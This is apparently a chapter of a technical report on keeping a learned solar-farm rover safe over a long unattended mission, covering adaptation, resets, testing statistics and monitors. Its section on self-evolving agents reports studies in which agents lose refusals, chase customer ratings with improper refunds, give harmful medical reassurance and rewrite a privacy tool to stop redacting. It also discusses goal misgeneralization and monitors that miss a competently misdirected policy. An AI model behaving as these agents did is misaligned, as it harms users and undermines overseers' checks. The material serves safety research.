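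Clearing a language-model agent's context also removes its instructions, so the tester has to restate them. Any recovery might then be due to the reminder rather than the missing history. The tester can separate these effects by adding the reminder to one copy of the agent without clearing its context. If the reminder works, that still does not prove that the agent had forgotten its instructions. In the programming sessions, one short reminder restored the assistant's manner in nearly all the models tested, but control messages suggested that part of the effect came from the interruption itself. Automatic context summaries, which many agents use to save space, did not reliably restore the manner.

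If the memory is at fault, the designers could clear it every night, so that the policy never runs for longer than it did in training. Ordinary software could keep a list of the rows the rover has inspected and pass it to the policy each morning, provided that training did the same. Clearing the memory would prevent most trouble from old memories, but it would not reset the farm, and a rover that seeks row ends would still drive to them every morning.

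## Deciding whether the policy may go on learning

If software clears the rover's memory every night, the policy that starts work on day 900 is the one the designers tested, but the lens, the wheels and the farm have changed. A frozen policy with memory can still adjust within a day to conditions like those of its training, but it may fail in conditions that the simulator never produced. A policy that keeps updating its weights might cope with those too. But there is no reward signal on the farm, so it has to learn from a substitute, and it can get better at the substitute while photographing fewer cracks.

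The designers have four main options:

| Option | What changes on the farm | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Only the policy's short-term memory | The weights in year three are the tested ones | Performance falls as the rover and the farm leave the range of training |
| Adapting perception or dynamics only | The part that processes images, or the model of how the rover moves | It can follow dust, glare and worn wheels | The altered part feeds the part that decides where to go |
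| Adapting with resets | Some or all weights, until the original ones return | An error lasts only until the next reset | Each reset also discards useful learning |
| Learning freely | Any weights, rules or stored advice | The rover could acquire new skills | Errors accumulate, and no reward exposes them |

Most of the evidence on these options comes from image classifiers and language-model agents, with only a few results from robots.

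### How a model learns from its own mistakes

Test-time adaptation means updating a deployed model from unlabelled inputs, without reward or correct answers. Tent, an influential method for image classifiers, uses the classifier's own confidence as its signal. For each picture, the classifier gives every possible answer a probability p. Tent computes the entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible answers

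and adjusts some of the weights so that H falls. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out and zero when one answer has a probability of 1, so each update makes the classifier more confident.

This often helps at first, because many of the guesses are right, but it also reinforces the wrong ones. Suppose dust on the lens leaves the rover's crack detector 60% confident that a cracked panel is intact, which gives an entropy of 0.67. Raising that confidence to 99% lowers the entropy to 0.06, but the answer is still wrong. The detector will now probably misjudge similar cracks too, and later updates will build on those mistakes. A detector that calls every panel intact with complete certainty has the lowest possible entropy. When a model ends up giving the same few answers whatever the input, researchers call it model collapse.

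Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, showed how common the problem was using a benchmark in which one kind of image corruption gradually fades while another grows, as when fog turns to rain. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the previous standard test. They counted a method as collapsed if its accuracy fell below the frozen model's. Their own method, RDumb, adapts the model with the loss function of an earlier method, ETA, and restores the original weights every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images.

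| Method | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New image statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA: restores 0.1% of the weights at each step | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA: ignores uncertain and repetitive predictions | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA: ETA with a penalty for leaving the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
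| RDumb: ETA's loss with full resets | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

RDumb differs from ETA mainly in its resets, which raised accuracy at medium difficulty from 1.1% to 38.9%. On the older, shorter benchmark, ETA had averaged 43.8% and shown no sign of collapse. Designers who test an adapting rover for only a week could likewise miss a later collapse.

EATA scored higher than the frozen model at all three difficulty levels, but not with every network. When the image model was a vision transformer instead, EATA scored 38.5% at medium difficulty, compared with 42.0% for the frozen version.

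The second row of the table describes a much milder form of adaptation. The network normally rescales its internal signals using averages and spreads from training. This method recomputes those figures for each batch of 64 images and retains nothing afterwards, so errors cannot build up across batches. It achieved between half and two thirds of RDumb's improvement over the frozen model. A similar adjustment might correct for much of the effect of dust on the rover's lens, provided each batch contains a representative mix of images. A batch taken entirely at dusk beside one shed would give misleading statistics.

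### When to reset, and how much

A fixed schedule sometimes resets a model that is working well and sometimes fails to reset one that is collapsing. Each full reset also discards everything the model has learned about current conditions, so accuracy drops until the model adapts again. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called ASR.

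ASR averages the network's raw outputs over a batch, converts them into one set of probabilities p̂, and computes the concentration of the predictions:

C = Σ p̂ log p̂, summed over the possible answers

C is the entropy of the predictions with the sign reversed. With 1,000 possible answers, C is −6.9 if the predictions are evenly spread and 0 if they all fall on one answer. ASR resets the model when C rises above its running average. The further C rises, the more layers ASR restores, starting from the output, where the damage from wrong labels tends to begin. Another term in the training loss then pulls weights that mattered earlier back towards their past averages.

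The team separately added ASR and RDumb's fixed resets to ROID, a stronger method that keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones. On the hardest level of the same benchmark, ROID scored 12.48% alone, 15.41% with fixed resets, and 22.21% with ASR. On the easy and medium levels, fixed resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy, while ASR raised it by about two points. When the corruptions changed at irregular times, fixed resets no longer helped on the hard level either (15.99%, against 16.51% without them), but ASR still reached 21.56%. Both parts of ASR contributed. In a separate test, the complete method scored 21.36%, compared with 17.16% when it reset at a fixed interval and 15.99% when it always reset every layer.

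The same study gives another reason to be cautious about methods that seem stable. Press and colleagues had measured a score of 8.7% for EATA on the hard level, but when Lim and colleagues reran it, it scored 0.82%, below the frozen model's 1.27%.

ASR's alarm would suit the rover poorly. The benchmark has 1,000 kinds of object in roughly equal numbers, so a collapse changes the mix of answers sharply. If only 1% of the rover's pictures show a crack, a healthy detector answers "intact" about 99% of the time. About 53% of batches of 64 pictures would contain no crack, and on those a detector that had collapsed to always answering "intact" would give the same answers as a healthy one. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets were harmless, and even helpful, in one of their tests. If that also holds for the rover, its designers can err toward resetting too often.

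A rough calculation shows what is at stake in choosing the interval. Suppose adaptation goes wrong on any given day with a probability of 0.2%, and the rover then wastes every day until the next reset. With no resets, it would waste an average of about 650 of its 1,095 days. With a reset every n days, and a tenth of a day lost to relearning after each one, the share of time lost is about

0.002 × n/2 + 0.1/n

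This is smallest at n = √(2 × 0.1/0.002) = 10 days, where the rover loses about 2% of its time, or 22 days in three years. Adaptation is worthwhile only if a rover with a frozen policy would lose more than 22 days of work to dust and wear. These figures are invented, and real ones would have to come from simulated missions, where the daily risk may well grow as the farm changes.

Resets also make an adapting policy easier to test. Without them, the designers would have to examine a learning process that runs for three years, where an unusual week early on can affect everything after it. With a reset every ten days, they can simulate many ten-day stretches from the same starting weights, with new and old wheels, in clean and dusty conditions. But each reset restores whatever goal the policy learned in simulation, even if that goal is wrong.

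### Letting a robot learn from its own movements

Unlike an image classifier, a robot can use its own commands and what it observes after them as feedback. Robohub's *Self-supervised policy adaptation during deployment* (2021) describes PAD, a method that uses this feedback. PAD splits the policy into an encoder, which turns camera images into a compact description, and a head, which chooses actions from that description. A second head takes the descriptions of two consecutive images and predicts the action the robot took between them.

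In simulation, the encoder learns from both tasks at once, earning reward and predicting actions. On the real robot, only the second signal remains. The robot moves, compares the predicted action with the command it actually gave, and updates the encoder at every step:

new encoder weights = old encoder weights − gradient of the prediction error

The head that chooses actions stays fixed during these updates. The researchers trained robot-arm policies in simulation and ran them on a real arm with an uncalibrated camera, including on a tablecloth with more friction and under moving disco lights. With the updates, the policies succeeded almost as often as they had in simulation. Adaptation helped most when the real set-up differed from the simulated one in several ways at once.

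Robohub states that the method relies on two assumptions. The first is that the task stays the same, so that errors come from a poor model of the world and not from a wrong objective. The second is that a change to the encoder that improves its predictions of the robot's actions usually improves the robot's reward too. Both are plausible for a robot working at a table under unfamiliar lighting. The prediction error rises when the friction or lighting changes, so it contains information about those changes.

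PAD's prediction error contains no information about the goal. If the rover turns left towards a row end while a cracked panel stands on its right, the prediction "turn left" is still correct because that was the command. A rover that pursues cracks and one that pursues row ends can both reach a prediction error of zero. PAD can therefore help a rover reach its chosen destination but cannot detect that the destination is wrong.

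Over three years, the updates could also damage the policy's pursuit of the right goal. Predicting wheel commands requires the encoder to register the ground, the posts and the edges of the panels, but hardly ever a thin crack, so the signal would not stop the encoder from gradually losing the features that the fixed head uses to recognize cracks. The rover might then rely on row ends because they are still easy to recognize. The short robot trials could not test for this. The designers can avoid the problem by using one network that estimates the rover's movement and may adapt, and a separate one that recognizes cracks and doesn't learn from this signal.

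### Slippery Ant: a learner that stops learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested whether a learner that keeps receiving reward can keep up with a changing world, as it should if missing reward is the only obstacle. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor, so that it had to relearn how to walk. Throughout, the simulator correctly rewarded the ant for moving forward quickly and efficiently.

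The ant walked well until the first change in friction and then did worse after each one. Performance also collapsed when the researchers held the friction constant. It improved for about 3 million steps before collapsing, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Most units in the network had become inactive, and the weights had kept growing. Two remedies largely worked when the friction changed. L2 regularization continually pulls the weights towards zero, and continual backpropagation also resets a few little-used units to random values during training.

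*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, October 2026) traces the collapse to a single quantity, the width σ of the bell curve from which PPO with continuous actions randomly draws each command. The network sets the curve's centre, and σ determines how much the robot experiments. As training succeeds, σ tends to shrink. The paper proves, under fairly mild conditions, that the gradient then grows at least as fast as 1/σ and the curvature of the training objective at least as fast as 1/σ². When the curve is very narrow, even a tiny shift of its centre greatly changes the probability of a given action. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the curvature rises about a hundredfold and the largest stable learning step becomes about a hundred times smaller, so a learning rate that suited the first million steps can later ruin the policy.

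They tested this on the ant in two ways:

- **Smaller learning steps.** They let σ shrink as usual but reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ². The collapse disappeared, but the ant levelled off at a reward slightly above 2,000, while the better methods reached about 4,000. It had become stable without regaining the ability to adapt, presumably because it hardly tried any new ways of walking.
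- **A copied σ.** They gave standard PPO the same values of σ over time as a run with L2 regularization, but no regularization. It did as well as the regularized run.

In this benchmark, L2 regularization seems to work mainly by keeping σ from shrinking. With the random variation switched off for the final comparison, continual backpropagation earned about 20% less reward than L2 regularization alone, which reverses the ranking in the original study. This explanation does not cover the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues also found in image classifiers, which have no σ.

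Grieco and colleagues then trained a robot arm in simulation to reach target positions, locked its first joint and continued training. Resetting σ to its original value let the policy solve the altered task within 100 training rounds, while policies without the reset adapted far less well. The reset also helped on a real arm, although the team tested only one policy per method there.

The ant couldn't walk after the collapse, so this is a capability failure, not goal misgeneralization. The ant had lost the ability to learn, which differs from forgetting because a network that has only forgotten a skill can relearn it.

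The experiment mainly weakens the hope that the rover could keep learning from reward sent over an occasional radio link. The rover makes only about a million decisions in three years, fewer than the ant made before its first change of floor. But it will have had far more practice in simulation, so it may already have lost much of its ability to learn by the time it leaves. The reward might then achieve little unless the designers had preserved that ability. A larger σ would help preserve it, but would also cause more random wheel movements beside glass panels and ditches.

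### Agents that learn by keeping notes

A system can also learn without changing its weights, by storing notes, rules or tools and using them in later tasks. This differs from goal drift within one growing context because the stored material remains after a restart. In studies of language-model agents, systems that improve this way are called self-evolving.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software problems three times and write down strategies that had helped. None of the problems involved harmful requests. When they then asked the agent for harmful code, adding these strategies to its context cut its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the rate of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the strategies only as reference raised refusals to 66.9%. Because the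 comparison was with an empty memory, it does not separate the effect of the strategies' advice from that of filling the context with coding material.

A second experiment by Shao and colleagues comes closer to showing an agent with a wrong goal. A simulated customer-service agent stored its past actions together with the ratings customers gave it. It behaved acceptably for dozens of rounds, then changed abruptly at round 60. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and that it then treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. In a larger set of hand-written cases, seven leading models given similar histories often chose whatever had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the customer or the company. None of them did so without the stored history. One medical agent with a record of success with reassurance advised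 a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Because the researchers wrote these histories, the cases show that a misleading record can redirect an agent, but not how often agents would build up such a record on their own.

Further learning can make a policy worse even when the feedback is accurate. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents mathematics problems that they could solve by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On easy problems, using the tool usually reduced the net reward by 0.5 units. On hard ones, it was worth using whenever it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points (0.5/5 = 0.1). The researchers trained one model to use the tool appropriately, then gave it rounds of easy problems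 and kept the results in its context. After five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. The version without that training lost less accuracy, falling from 54.8% to 50.3%.

All the feedback in that experiment was correct. But on the easy problems, "avoid the tool" and "earn as much as possible" led to the same behavior, just as the rover's two goals do on farms with cracks only at row ends. Stored experience can therefore bring back, after deployment, the ambiguity that the designers worked to remove from training.

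Early results can also push agents back towards their trained behaviour. In another test by Han and colleagues, eight agents trained against collusion repeatedly chose whether to collude. When success required only two or four colluders, early successes led more of the group to collude. When it required six or eight, early failures reduced collusion, often to almost nothing by the third round.

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to show that self-improvement itself causes such failures. Their personal assistants could revise their operating rules, memory procedures or tools while working on ordinary requests. The researchers then froze each assistant and gave it new tasks, alongside a copy that had never revised anything. The self-evolving assistants completed 47.2% of these tasks and the copies completed 35.7%. The self-evolving assistants also failed the safety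 criteria in 316 of 720 tests, while the copies failed in none.

The copies' failure rate of zero is largely a product of the method, because an automated search had rewritten the tasks to find cases where the evolved assistant failed and its copy did not. Across all the candidate tasks the search produced, evolved assistants failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies in 833 (24%). This eight-point gap better indicates the size of the effect, though it too comes from tasks written to provoke failures. In the selected tests, failures were most common with revised tools (56%), compared with 39% for revised rules and 37% for revised memory procedures. One assistant rewrote a tool that had removed private details by default so that it removed them only on request. A bad tool is also hard to detect from an agent's reasoning, which can look harmless while the tool does the damage.

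### A frozen robot policy with a changing memory

Robots have begun to use the same kind of memory. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ROBO-COP, a system in which a language model plans each task and decides when to use scripted movements and when to call the robot policy π0.5. After every attempt, the language model records what worked and what failed. A baseline used the same planner and memory but kept the policy's weights frozen. Both versions made 100 attempts at each of ten simulated tasks and were then tested on 50 new starting arrangements with their memory also fixed.

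On the block-sorting task, the frozen-policy baseline succeeded in 61% of its 100 attempts but in only 6% of the final tests. The 61% is an average over the whole run. Success had already declined late in the run, and the final tests used the memory saved at that point. Since neither the policy nor the planning model had changed, the saved notes are the most likely cause. But this remains uncertain, because there was only one run and the researchers did not repeat the final tests with an earlier copy of the memory. We also can't tell from the figures whether the robot pursued a different goal or merely sorted badly. Memory was not harmful in general, since the baseline did better in the final tests than its average during the run on five of the ten tasks and worse on the other five.

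Calling a system "frozen" is therefore misleading if its notes can still change. Even with frozen weights, the rover would still be learning if its designer let it write "row ends are the best place to look" in a permanent file.

The full ROBO-COP system also retrains its policy on the successful parts of its own attempts. It tests each new version for up to 25 attempts and keeps it only if it has learned the intended skills without noticeably losing others. Five of twelve new versions failed this check. Average success in the final tests was 73.8%, compared with 64.8% for the baseline and 65.8% for a system that retrained on a fixed schedule and kept every version without checking it. Retraining alone added one percentage point, and most of the improvement came with better decisions about when to retrain and which versions to keep. In a test with real robots, forcing an update that the system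 had skipped, and adopting it without the check, gave a success rate of 20%, compared with 40% for the unchanged policy.

The rover cannot use this procedure. ROBO-COP's checks depend on models that detect from images whether a step succeeded, which is feasible when the task is to put a cup in a bin. On the farm, a comparable check would need information about the cracks that the rover never visited. Zhang and colleagues also needed people to reset the scene between attempts on the real robots.

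Two of their ideas do carry over. First, the rover can store several thousand labelled photographs from before departure, some with artificial dust, and test any altered crack detector on them before using it. This would expose a detector that had collapsed or could no longer recognise cracks, though it could not prove that the detector will work in the dust of year three. Second, whenever ROBO-COP adopts or rejects a new version, it marks earlier advice against using the policy as unverified, because that advice may describe a version no longer in use. Similarly, if the rover has to restore its crack detector, it should treat every row it inspected since the detector last passed its test as uninspected.

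### What the rover may change

The evidence supports letting a part adapt when the rover can measure whether the part is right. The rover can compare its predicted movement with the movement its sensors recorded, so its motion model can adapt to wheel wear for years without frequent resets. The crack detector learns only from its own guesses, so it needs a reset about every ten days even if nothing seems wrong. No signal on the farm shows whether the rover is looking in the right places. If it learned from photographs per hour instead, it would favour row ends for as long as most cracks formed there.

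| Part of the rover | May it change? | From what signal | When it returns to its tested state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of image brightness and contrast | Yes | Averages over recent pictures from all parts of the rows | Every morning |
| Motion model: wheel slip, braking distance, motor delay | Yes, within limits measured on worn parts | The difference between predicted and measured movement | When the original model predicts a day's driving better |
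| Crack detector | Frozen by default; a few weights may adapt if simulated missions show a clear gain | Its own confident predictions, with a test on the stored labelled photographs | Every ten days, and at once if it fails that test |
| Choice of where to drive and what to photograph | No | None is available | It never leaves it |
| The policy's short-term memory | Yes | Current observations | Every night |
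| List of inspected rows, kept by ordinary software | Yes | Place and time of each visit | Each entry expires in time for a new visit within the 30-day limit; recent entries lapse if the detector fails its test |
| General advice drawn from experience, such as "row ends are best" | No | None that covers the panels it did not visit | The rover does not store any |
| The rules in this table | No | None | They never change |

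## How much testing a claim about years of operation needs

Because most of the rover's parts are fixed, the designers can test nearly the same machine they will leave on the farm. They need more days of testing for a longer mission, because a situation that is rare on any one day becomes likely to occur at some point.

### Rare situations over a long mission

Suppose that each day brings a 0.1% chance of a harmful situation that separates the intended goal from a proxy, such as hail that cracks panels mid-row. The rover gets through n days without one with probability 0.999ⁿ, so

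chance of at least one = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of meeting such a situation is 3.0% in 30 days, 30.6% in a year and 66.6% in three years. A rover that seeks row ends would very likely pass a month's trial but would probably meet such a situation before its mission ends.

The calculation assumes that every day has the same independent chance of being harmful, but real weather clusters and sites differ. If harmful days come in spells of ten, a rate of 0.1% means one spell in about 10,000 days. The chance of meeting one in three years falls to roughly 10%, but each spell can do ten days' damage. If one farm in ten has a daily chance of 1% and the others have none, the average is still 0.1%, but the rover is almost certain to meet the situation on the first kind of farm and never will on the rest.

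A risk that grows is the hardest to catch early. If the daily chance rises steadily from zero to 0.2% over the three years, the chance for the whole mission is still about two thirds, but the chance for the first 30 days is only 0.08%.

### The rule of three

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a failure to prove themselves. The same formula works for days. If a machine fails on any given day with probability F, it survives n days with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. The testers choose n so that a machine this bad would have only a 5% chance of passing:

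(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small F the logarithm of 1 − F is about −F, so n ≈ 3/F. This is called the "rule of three". After n days without a failure, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the daily chance of failure is at most 3/n. The 95% means that a rover worse than the claim would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular rover meets the claim is a different number, because it also depends on how common bad rovers were to begin with.

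Suppose the designers want to claim at most a 1% chance of failure over 1,095 days. The daily failure probability F must then satisfy (1 − F)¹⁰⁹⁵ = 0.99, which gives F = 0.0000092, or one failure in about 109,000 days. By the rule of three, they would need about 326,000 failure-free test days, or 894 years. This equals 298 complete missions. The required number of missions is the same whatever the mission length, so a 30-day mission would need only about 8,900 test days.

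| Testing without a failure | Chance of failure in 1,095 days that it still allows |
|---|---|
| One week | Nearly 100% |
| One full mission | 95% |
| 10 missions | 26% |
| 100 missions | 3% |
| 298 missions (326,000 days) | 1% |

A good rover can easily fail this test. If its true risk is 0.5% per mission, half the limit the designers want to claim, it gets through 298 missions without a failure only 22% of the time. Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for tests with some failures. Allowing one failure raises the required testing to about 517,000 days.

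### What simulated days leave out

A simulator could cover 894 years of rover operation in less than three weeks at the speed of OpenAI's 2018 robot-hand simulation, about two years of experience per hour. It also records every failure, whereas finding every failure on a real farm would take a full inspection. The survey *Physical AI* notes that real attempts use up time, equipment and energy, and often need people to supervise them or reset the scene.

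However, the rule of three applies only to conditions like those of the test. A colleague on a mailing list estimated from RAND's graph that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each might be enough for ordinary crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Thomas (2016) added that the miles must cover "the same range and frequency of conditions" as those of human drivers. If all simulated cracks are at row ends, a rover that seeks row ends will pass all 326,000 days. If mid-row hail damage occurs on 0.1% of simulated days, the test includes about 326 such days, and nearly all of the test's chance of exposing that rover comes from them.

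More simulated days reduce uncertainty only about situations the simulator can produce. Suppose the designers think there is a 5% chance that something they did not foresee on the farm will make the rover fail. The total risk is then at least 5%, no matter how many more days they simulate.

Running many copies at once has a related limit. A thousand copies of one policy in a thousand different simulated farms sample situations fairly, but they all have the same goal, so a situation that exposes a wrong goal in one copy would expose it in all of them. Driverless cars in a fleet share software faults in the same way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, reports that seven Waymo taxis drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction on a single day in May 2026. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the filing estimates that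 100% of them had the defect.

To sample goals, the designers would have to train several policies from different random starting weights and run the conflict tests on each. If 20 policies all pass, they can claim with 95% confidence that at most 14% of training runs produce a policy that fails those tests. That is useful evidence about the training method, but the policy they deploy still needs its own tests. If they retrain it afterwards, the count of failure-free days restarts from zero.

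### Short tests and old rovers

The rule of three assumes that a failure is as likely on day 1 as on day 1,000. Suppose a fault appears only after day 600, and only in 30% of missions. The designers could run 326,000 one-day tests on fresh rovers and never see it. Ten full missions would take a thirtieth as many test days and have a 97% chance of revealing it. AutoEval's robot tests ran for two months, but each trial lasted less than two minutes. OpenAI found in July 2026 that evaluations designed for shorter runs had missed failures of a long-running model.

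In simulation, the designers can use the whole budget to run 298 full-length missions. Real rovers can't be sped up, so testing 298 of them side by side would still take three years, and on one farm they would all be exposed to the same three years of weather.

Kalra and Paddock list accelerated testing among the methods that could supplement road miles. For the rover, this means bringing forward the things that change with time:

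| What changes with time | How to bring it forward | What the shortcut may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels, motors and battery | Fit parts that have aged on a test rig | Parts may age in different proportions on the farm |
| List of inspected rows and the motion model | Load versions saved late in a simulated mission | Errors that only real sensors would introduce |
| The backlog of mid-row cracks | Arrange cracked panels as a simulated mission left them on day 1,000 | Changes to the farm that the simulator cannot produce |
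| Seasons and storms | Test at several sites with different climates | Slow changes at one site, such as bushes growing between the rows |

This lets the engineers see how an old rover behaves in the first month of testing, but it doesn't give them as much evidence as three years of testing would. Thirty failure-free days on worn wheels still rule out only a daily failure chance above about 10% for a rover in that condition. The rig can also cause faults, since heating a battery enough to age it in weeks may damage it in ways that a summer at 45 °C would not.

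### Driverless cars as a check on the scale

Driverless cars have now covered distances that once seemed out of reach. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

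The 275 million miles was for their easiest case. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing a 20% improvement over human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites similar estimates of 5 billion miles from Volvo and 30 billion from Mobileye, but objects that formulas based on the bell curve are inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, because its formula doesn't use the bell curve.

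Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its earlier reported rate of over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July. All of those 271.3 million miles were on real roads, and driving them at 25 miles per hour around the clock would take about 452,000 days, more than the rover's whole test budget.

Waymo's safety record is good. Its comparison with human drivers shows 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. But the benchmarks cover only surface streets, and many of the problems occurred on freeways.

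After the May incidents, Waymo updated the software on its whole driverless fleet by the end of June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another update on 6 November, and within days three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November. *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) also describes a car that tried to pass a blockade of highway patrol vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls that followed covered all 4,488 driverless vehicles.

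Other situations were just as specific. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40-mph road, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that this one event led to restrictions the same day and a recall of 3,791 vehicles. In another case, a car followed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed.

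The school-bus failures are the most instructive for a long mission. In autumn 2025, cars that had stopped for a school bus drove off while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an August software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way. The cars already had a rule against blocking such vehicles, but it had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the miles driven before August did not test for this failure. Waymo installed a correction in November 2025. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) notes that most of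 the violations came after it was installed.

None of this establishes goal misgeneralization. According to the freeway filing, for instance, the cause was either wrong priorities or a failure to recognize the construction zone, and the second would be a perception problem. But the cars usually drove smoothly while doing the wrong thing. The freeway and school-bus incidents caused no collisions, so crash statistics could not have revealed them. Similarly, a count of overturned or stranded rovers would not reveal a rover that visits the wrong panels.

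Waymo's engineers could watch the fleet, restrict where it drove and send new software, and they still needed several attempts at some of these problems, while the rover's engineers get only one. The rover's tests do have a statistical advantage because they all measure a single policy, whereas Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven by many successive versions of the software.

### Combining statistics with an argument from structure

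Waymo describes its mileage as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to judge whether its cars are ready. In a safety case of their own, the rover's designers could argue that training included many levels where each known proxy fails, and that the finished policy passed its conflict tests.

This argument does not depend on how often hail falls, but it could fail if the policy follows a proxy that nobody listed. A statistical claim does not require a list of proxies, because a failure counts whatever its cause, but the test conditions have to match those on the farm. The designers can use the argument about proxies to decide which conditions to spend the statistical test days on.

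For a known kind of situation,

daily risk = daily chance of the situation × chance that the rover fails in it

The target daily risk was 0.0000092. If mid-row hail damage has a daily chance of 0.1%, the rover can fail in at most 0.92% of such situations to meet the target. Showing this takes about 325 failure-free conflict tests, compared with the original 326,000 days. The tests must differ from one another as real hailstorms do, because 325 runs of the same arrangement would amount to one test.

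The reduction in testing depends on the estimated daily chance of hail, which has to come from weather records. If the true chance is 1%, the same 325 tests allow a risk of nearly 10% over the mission. Even if the estimate is right, those tests use up the entire 1% risk allowance on hail. The designers could instead allot half the allowance to hail and half to everything else the simulator can produce. That would take about 650 conflict tests and 600 full simulated missions, all without a failure. Because either of the two claims could be wrong, the designers would have only 90% confidence that the total risk is within 1%.

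Neither part covers situations that the simulator omits, and real trials are too short to put a useful limit on how often these occur. If the engineers spend 100 days on real farms and encounter no such situations, they can claim only that these occur on at most 3% of days, which still allows more than 30 over three years. A rover with the right goal might handle every one, but the designers can't quantify that chance, so they should state the 1% as a claim about the situations they simulated. If the owners want a stronger claim, a technician's visit every 30 days would reduce the possible surprises between visits to about one.

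## Monitors and fallback states when no one can intervene

Testing cannot cover situations that the simulator omits, so some of the rover's safeguards must run on board. Rules and monitors can restrict a policy without changing its weights. But most existing monitors either hand control to a person or check for signs of incompetence, which a rover competently pursuing the wrong goal would not show.

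### LeLaR's Safety Cage

The learned controller that turned the InnoCube satellite in orbit ran inside what Djebko and colleagues call a Safety Cage. They first listed the ways a faulty controller could endanger the satellite. The main danger was fast rotation, because turning at more than 20 degrees per second strains the flexible antennas and makes radio contact and solar charging less reliable.

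The cage has two parts. The first caps the speed and torque of each reaction wheel, regardless of the network's output. The second is a monitoring program that runs separately from the control loop and compares the satellite's telemetry with limits that operators can adjust by radio. If the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second, the program immediately switches off the learned controller.

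A rough calculation shows why the satellite needs both parts. When a wheel speeds up from rest, the satellite turns the other way at

rotation rate = wheel speed × wheel inertia / satellite inertia

Based on the published inertias, a wheel at its cap of 1,500 rpm turns the satellite at about 12 degrees per second. Around the long axis, where the satellite is easiest to turn, the lower cap of 700 rpm still allows about 24 degrees per second, so only the monitor enforces the limit there.

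After a shutdown, the satellite sends no commands to its wheels, and it later turns them off to save power. It can remain in this state because solar panels on every long side let it gain energy even while tumbling. Switching off wheels that are still spinning can make the satellite rotate, which is another reason to cap their speed.

An operator then has to reset the system before the next experiment. Nobody could do this on the solar farm, so with the same design a brief fault could end the mission. The cage also does not check where the satellite points, so a controller that held the satellite still in the wrong direction would never exceed a limit.

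### Detecting unfamiliar situations and likely failures

Other monitors are designed to detect trouble before the machine reaches a physical limit. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes sensory shifts, which change what an agent observes, from semantic shifts, which change how its environment responds. For the rover, dust on the lens is a sensory shift and slippery ground is a semantic one. Hail that cracks panels in the middle of the rows is neither, because the rover sees and moves as before and only the places it should visit have changed.

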